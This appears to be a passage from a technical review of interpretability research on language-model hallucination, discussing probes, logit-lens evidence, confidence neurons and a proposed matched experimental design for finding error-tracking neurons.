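Sampling has more chances to pick a wrong token in a long answer. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) also argues, on theoretical grounds, that a Transformer has no strong tendency to return to the facts after one bad token, so it may continue with coherent but false text. If this is right, the neuron count in *SPD-Faith Bench* will include the effects of such tokens, because it covers whole responses.

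H-Neurons are less exposed to this problem because Gao and colleagues' ten-sample filter excludes most unlucky draws. Orgad and colleagues give an example of the kind of error that could still pass the filter. When they asked Mistral-7b-instruct which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. At that rate, ten samples would all be wrong about 71% of the time.

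### Signals before the answer

When a model samples its answers, a probe that predicts errors from the prompt alone doesn't show that the computation caused them. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 95% on half of the questions and 60% on the other half. Every error then comes from sampling, and greedy decoding would answer every question correctly. Yet a probe that only recognised the harder half would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.75.

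Orgad and colleagues used greedy decoding for their detection tests, which rules out random sampling as the cause of errors. At the last token of a TriviaQA question, their probes predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.76 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.77 for Llama3-8b-instruct. The models' internal activations can therefore be used to predict many errors before the answer begins.

However, much of this information is also visible in the output. A detector using only the answer's lowest token score did about as well as the probes on the question, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79 on the same questions. Probes on the answer did better, at 0.85 and 0.83.

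The medical results of Vankadaru and colleagues are similar, but harder to interpret. Their prompt probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 on the pooled questions, where recognising the dataset helps a lot. Within each of the two sets of exam questions, a prompt probe still reached 0.83 and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.55 to 0.68 for the three medical models. The evidence of a signal before the answer therefore comes mainly from Llama, and it would rule out unlucky sampling only if the model used greedy decoding.

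Using the probability of the output tokens to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.764 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.863 for the best probe. Since guessing gives 0.5, output probability alone achieves almost three quarters of the probe's improvement over guessing. The probe may have had an advantage, because the "Gen0" position it used is ambiguous and may already include the first token of the answer.

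In PMC-LLaMA, low output probability predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.266, so the model's more confident answers were more often wrong. Pooling the exam questions with the artificial PubMedQA questions could also produce this result. The model got more than 70% of the exam questions wrong but only 7% of the PubMedQA questions, and it may be more confident when it picks a letter from a list, as the exam questions require.

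### Right answers that the model does not give

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) applied both lenses to Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, to separate overridden answers from ones the model never retrieves. They wrote over 30,000 queries, with several wordings for the same kind of fact, and used greedy decoding. Given "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", the model continued with "mathematics". Given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information. The model had produced the fact under the first wording, so unless it had guessed, missing knowledge can't explain the second reply.

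The right answer ranked first among all tokens before the output layer in about 31% of the model's failures, compared with 78% of its successes. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model usually fails because it never extracts the fact, but sometimes because later layers suppress a fact it has extracted. These results are evidence for both the second and third rows of the first table.

The exact proportions are uncertain. When the model answered correctly, it must have computed the answer somewhere, but the logit lens ranked that answer first at a layer before the output only 78% of the time. If the lens misses answers equally often in failures, the right answer may have been ahead in about 40% of them (0.31 divided by 0.78). The lens also decodes only the next token, so it can miss an answer that comes a few words later. After "It is", for example, a model might be about to write "the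 field of mathematics".

Many of the failures were not hallucinations either. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of them by hand, and just over half named a wrong entity. The rest were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty, like the reply about Barrow.

With the tuned lens, right answers mostly emerged around layer 20, while wrong outputs were visible earlier. With the logit lens, wrong outputs became readable only in the last two layers. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a sharp rise around layer 20 in LLaVA-1.5 during ordinary image descriptions, so such a rise is not a sign of error.

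Jiang and colleagues found that feed-forward layers influenced the wrong outputs more than attention layers did. The feed-forward layers lowered the probability of the right answer and helped produce the wrong one in the final layer. A classifier given only the changes in the output token's probability from layer to layer detected failures with 88% success. These results are some of the best evidence for a difference in computation, because the model can recall the facts involved. But the classifier might partly be detecting expressions of uncertainty, or wordings that often fail.

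Orgad and colleagues tested whether a probe could identify right answers that a model rarely gives. They sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. On some TriviaQA questions, Mistral-7b-instruct gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once. Greedy decoding was right on 11% of these, a random sample on 15%, and the probe's choice on 53%. On the question about Wales, the probe's choice was "Blaenavon". Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

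A random sample is a weak baseline for this test, because it nearly always returns the frequent wrong answer. On the question about Wales, a method that chose at random between the two towns would be right half the time. On Winobias, a test in which a pronoun can refer to either of two people, the probe was right on 54% of such questions for Mistral-7b-instruct, hardly better than chance. For the other three models it was right on 65% to 70%. TriviaQA questions often received more than two different answers, so 53% is probably well above chance there, but choosing at random among the distinct answers would have been a fairer comparison.

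Recognising an answer is also easier than recalling it. The probe read the model's activations after the model had written "Blaenavon", so its success doesn't show that the answer was available when the model wrote "Caerleon". The logit lens would test that more directly.

Over all TriviaQA questions, the probe raised the accuracy of Mistral-7b-instruct from 63% to 71%. Choosing the most frequent answer would have achieved half of that gain. The probe didn't improve the accuracy of the base model, Mistral-7b. The method also can't help with questions on which none of the 30 samples is right, so it doesn't test for answers that the model encodes but never gives.

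### Familiarity and confidence

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for whatever determines whether a model declines to answer a question or makes something up. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on one group and not the other. The score for an "unknown" feature was:

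s = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

Some features separated the groups well for all four entity types. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

Adding the direction of the unknown-entity feature to the residual stream made the chat version of this model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. The added vector was about twice as long as the stream itself, which is a drastic change, but a gentler test gave a consistent result. Refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that no layer could write in this direction. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals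 only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown.

These features respond to whether a name is familiar, not to whether an answer is false. Ferrando and colleagues measured them at the last token of the name. If a prompt begins with a player's name, the feature has the same value at that token whether the question that follows is about his birthplace, which the model may have learned, or his shoe size, which it may not have. Gao and colleagues cite this study and one by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) as linking hallucination to specific neuron activations, but the features Ferrando and colleagues found are directions in the residual stream, and each may involve many neurons.

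An experiment by Cheang and colleagues shows that a model can learn to respond to familiarity when it is meant to respond to error. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, which are wrong answers with no strong link to the subject, and to keep answering questions it got right. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it had evidently not learned to refuse when it was about to be wrong.

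Some neurons may also reflect the model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes two types of these neurons. Entropy neurons flatten the output distribution, mostly through the normalisation step before the output. Token frequency neurons change how closely the distribution matches the overall frequency of tokens in text. A model's output tends to move towards these frequencies when its confidence is low.

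A small example shows how an entropy neuron could work. Suppose "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only tokens, with scores of 4 and 2. Softmax gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If a neuron doubles the length of the residual stream vector without favouring either city, normalisation then halves both scores, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. Greedy decoding still returns "Canberra", but sampling returns "Sydney" more than twice as often as before.

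The division between computation and decoding is therefore less clear than the first table suggests. The extra errors in this example come from sampling, but a neuron made them more likely. A study of sampled answers could find that this neuron predicts errors and contributes to them, although it does not change which answer is most probable.

Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that probes detect uncertainty much more easily than consistent error. They trained each probe to distinguish one type of behaviour on TriviaQA from all the others. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that received more than ten different answers in 30 samples, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those that received the same wrong answer at least half the time.

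### What a difference in activations shows

Neuron activity would differ between right and wrong answers even if hallucination involved no special process. A model's weights are fixed, so identical activations in the last layer would produce identical probabilities. Activations must therefore differ whenever the model favours different answers, even if both are right, so a difference between right and wrong answers is little evidence of a special process on its own.

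When a model is sampled repeatedly on the same prompt, its activations are the same in every run until it draws the first token. No neuron measured before then can distinguish a run that will output "Canberra" from one that will output "Sydney".

Ruling out a decoding error also doesn't establish a systematic shift in computation, because a model's computation can produce a wrong answer through the same process that usually produces right ones. If the model has never learned where a footballer was born, it may complete the sentence with a plausible town in the same way it would complete it with a town it had learned. The associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied also fit this description, since they depend on the same parts of the model as correct recall.

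*Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that certain feed-forward layers are especially engaged when a model writes facts: layers 12–18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20–26 of 32 in Mistral-7B and, less distinctly, 12–18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The signal from these layers was close to zero for function words and high for names, numbers and answers. It was weaker when those words were hallucinated, but still generally raised. The same layers therefore seem to be involved in both correct and hallucinated answers, which fits weak recall better than a separate pathway for hallucination.

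### A matched comparison

To find neurons that track error itself, one would need right and wrong answers that are alike in familiarity, difficulty and confidence. For confidence, this means filling all four cells of a table like this one, with greedy answers:

| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Canberra 90%, Sydney 5% | Canberra 45%, Sydney 40% |
| Wrong | Sydney 90%, Canberra 5% | Sydney 45%, Canberra 40% |

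A neuron that tracks error should respond differently across the rows (right and wrong answers), and one that tracks uncertainty should respond differently across the columns (confident and unsure answers). The two kinds of neuron are easy to confuse in ordinary data, because models are unsure of most of their wrong answers and confident in most of their right ones. If a model were unsure of 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, a neuron that responded only to uncertainty would detect errors with an AUROC of 0.80 overall, but only 0.50, which is chance, within either column.

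Cheang and colleagues' associated errors come close to filling the "confident and wrong" cell. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of the answer did not distinguish them from correct answers (AUROC 0.49), and neither did the popularity of the subject. A probe on the last token still did somewhat better than chance, reaching 0.63 in Mistral-7B. The weak signal that remains after this rough matching might reflect error, or just the type of question, if the model makes more of these mistakes about birthplaces than about, say, employers.

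Comparing different wordings of the same fact, as Jiang and colleagues did, would control for the type of question. The wordings also need to be balanced between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gives Australia's capital correctly under wording 1 but not wording 2, and Peru's under wording 2 but not wording 1. Each country and each wording then appears once among the right answers and once among the wrong ones. Subtracting the average activation for right answers from the average for wrong ones cancels any part that depends only on the country or only on the wording.

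Researchers could repeat this over many pairs of facts, keeping only pairs in which the right and wrong answers had similar output probabilities. They should take the measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the answer can affect them, and leave out refusals. Pairs of facts that the model gets right under both wordings would show how large a difference to expect when the model makes no error.

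If some neurons still differed on facts not used to select them, the logit lens could show whether the right answer scored higher than the wrong one in an earlier layer. Patching could then test whether the neurons contribute to the error, which matters because suppressing neurons that predict errors has not clearly improved accuracy. This would involve replacing the neurons' activations on the failing wording with those from the successful wording, then comparing how many answers are corrected with how many are corrected by patching random neurons that write equally large vectors.
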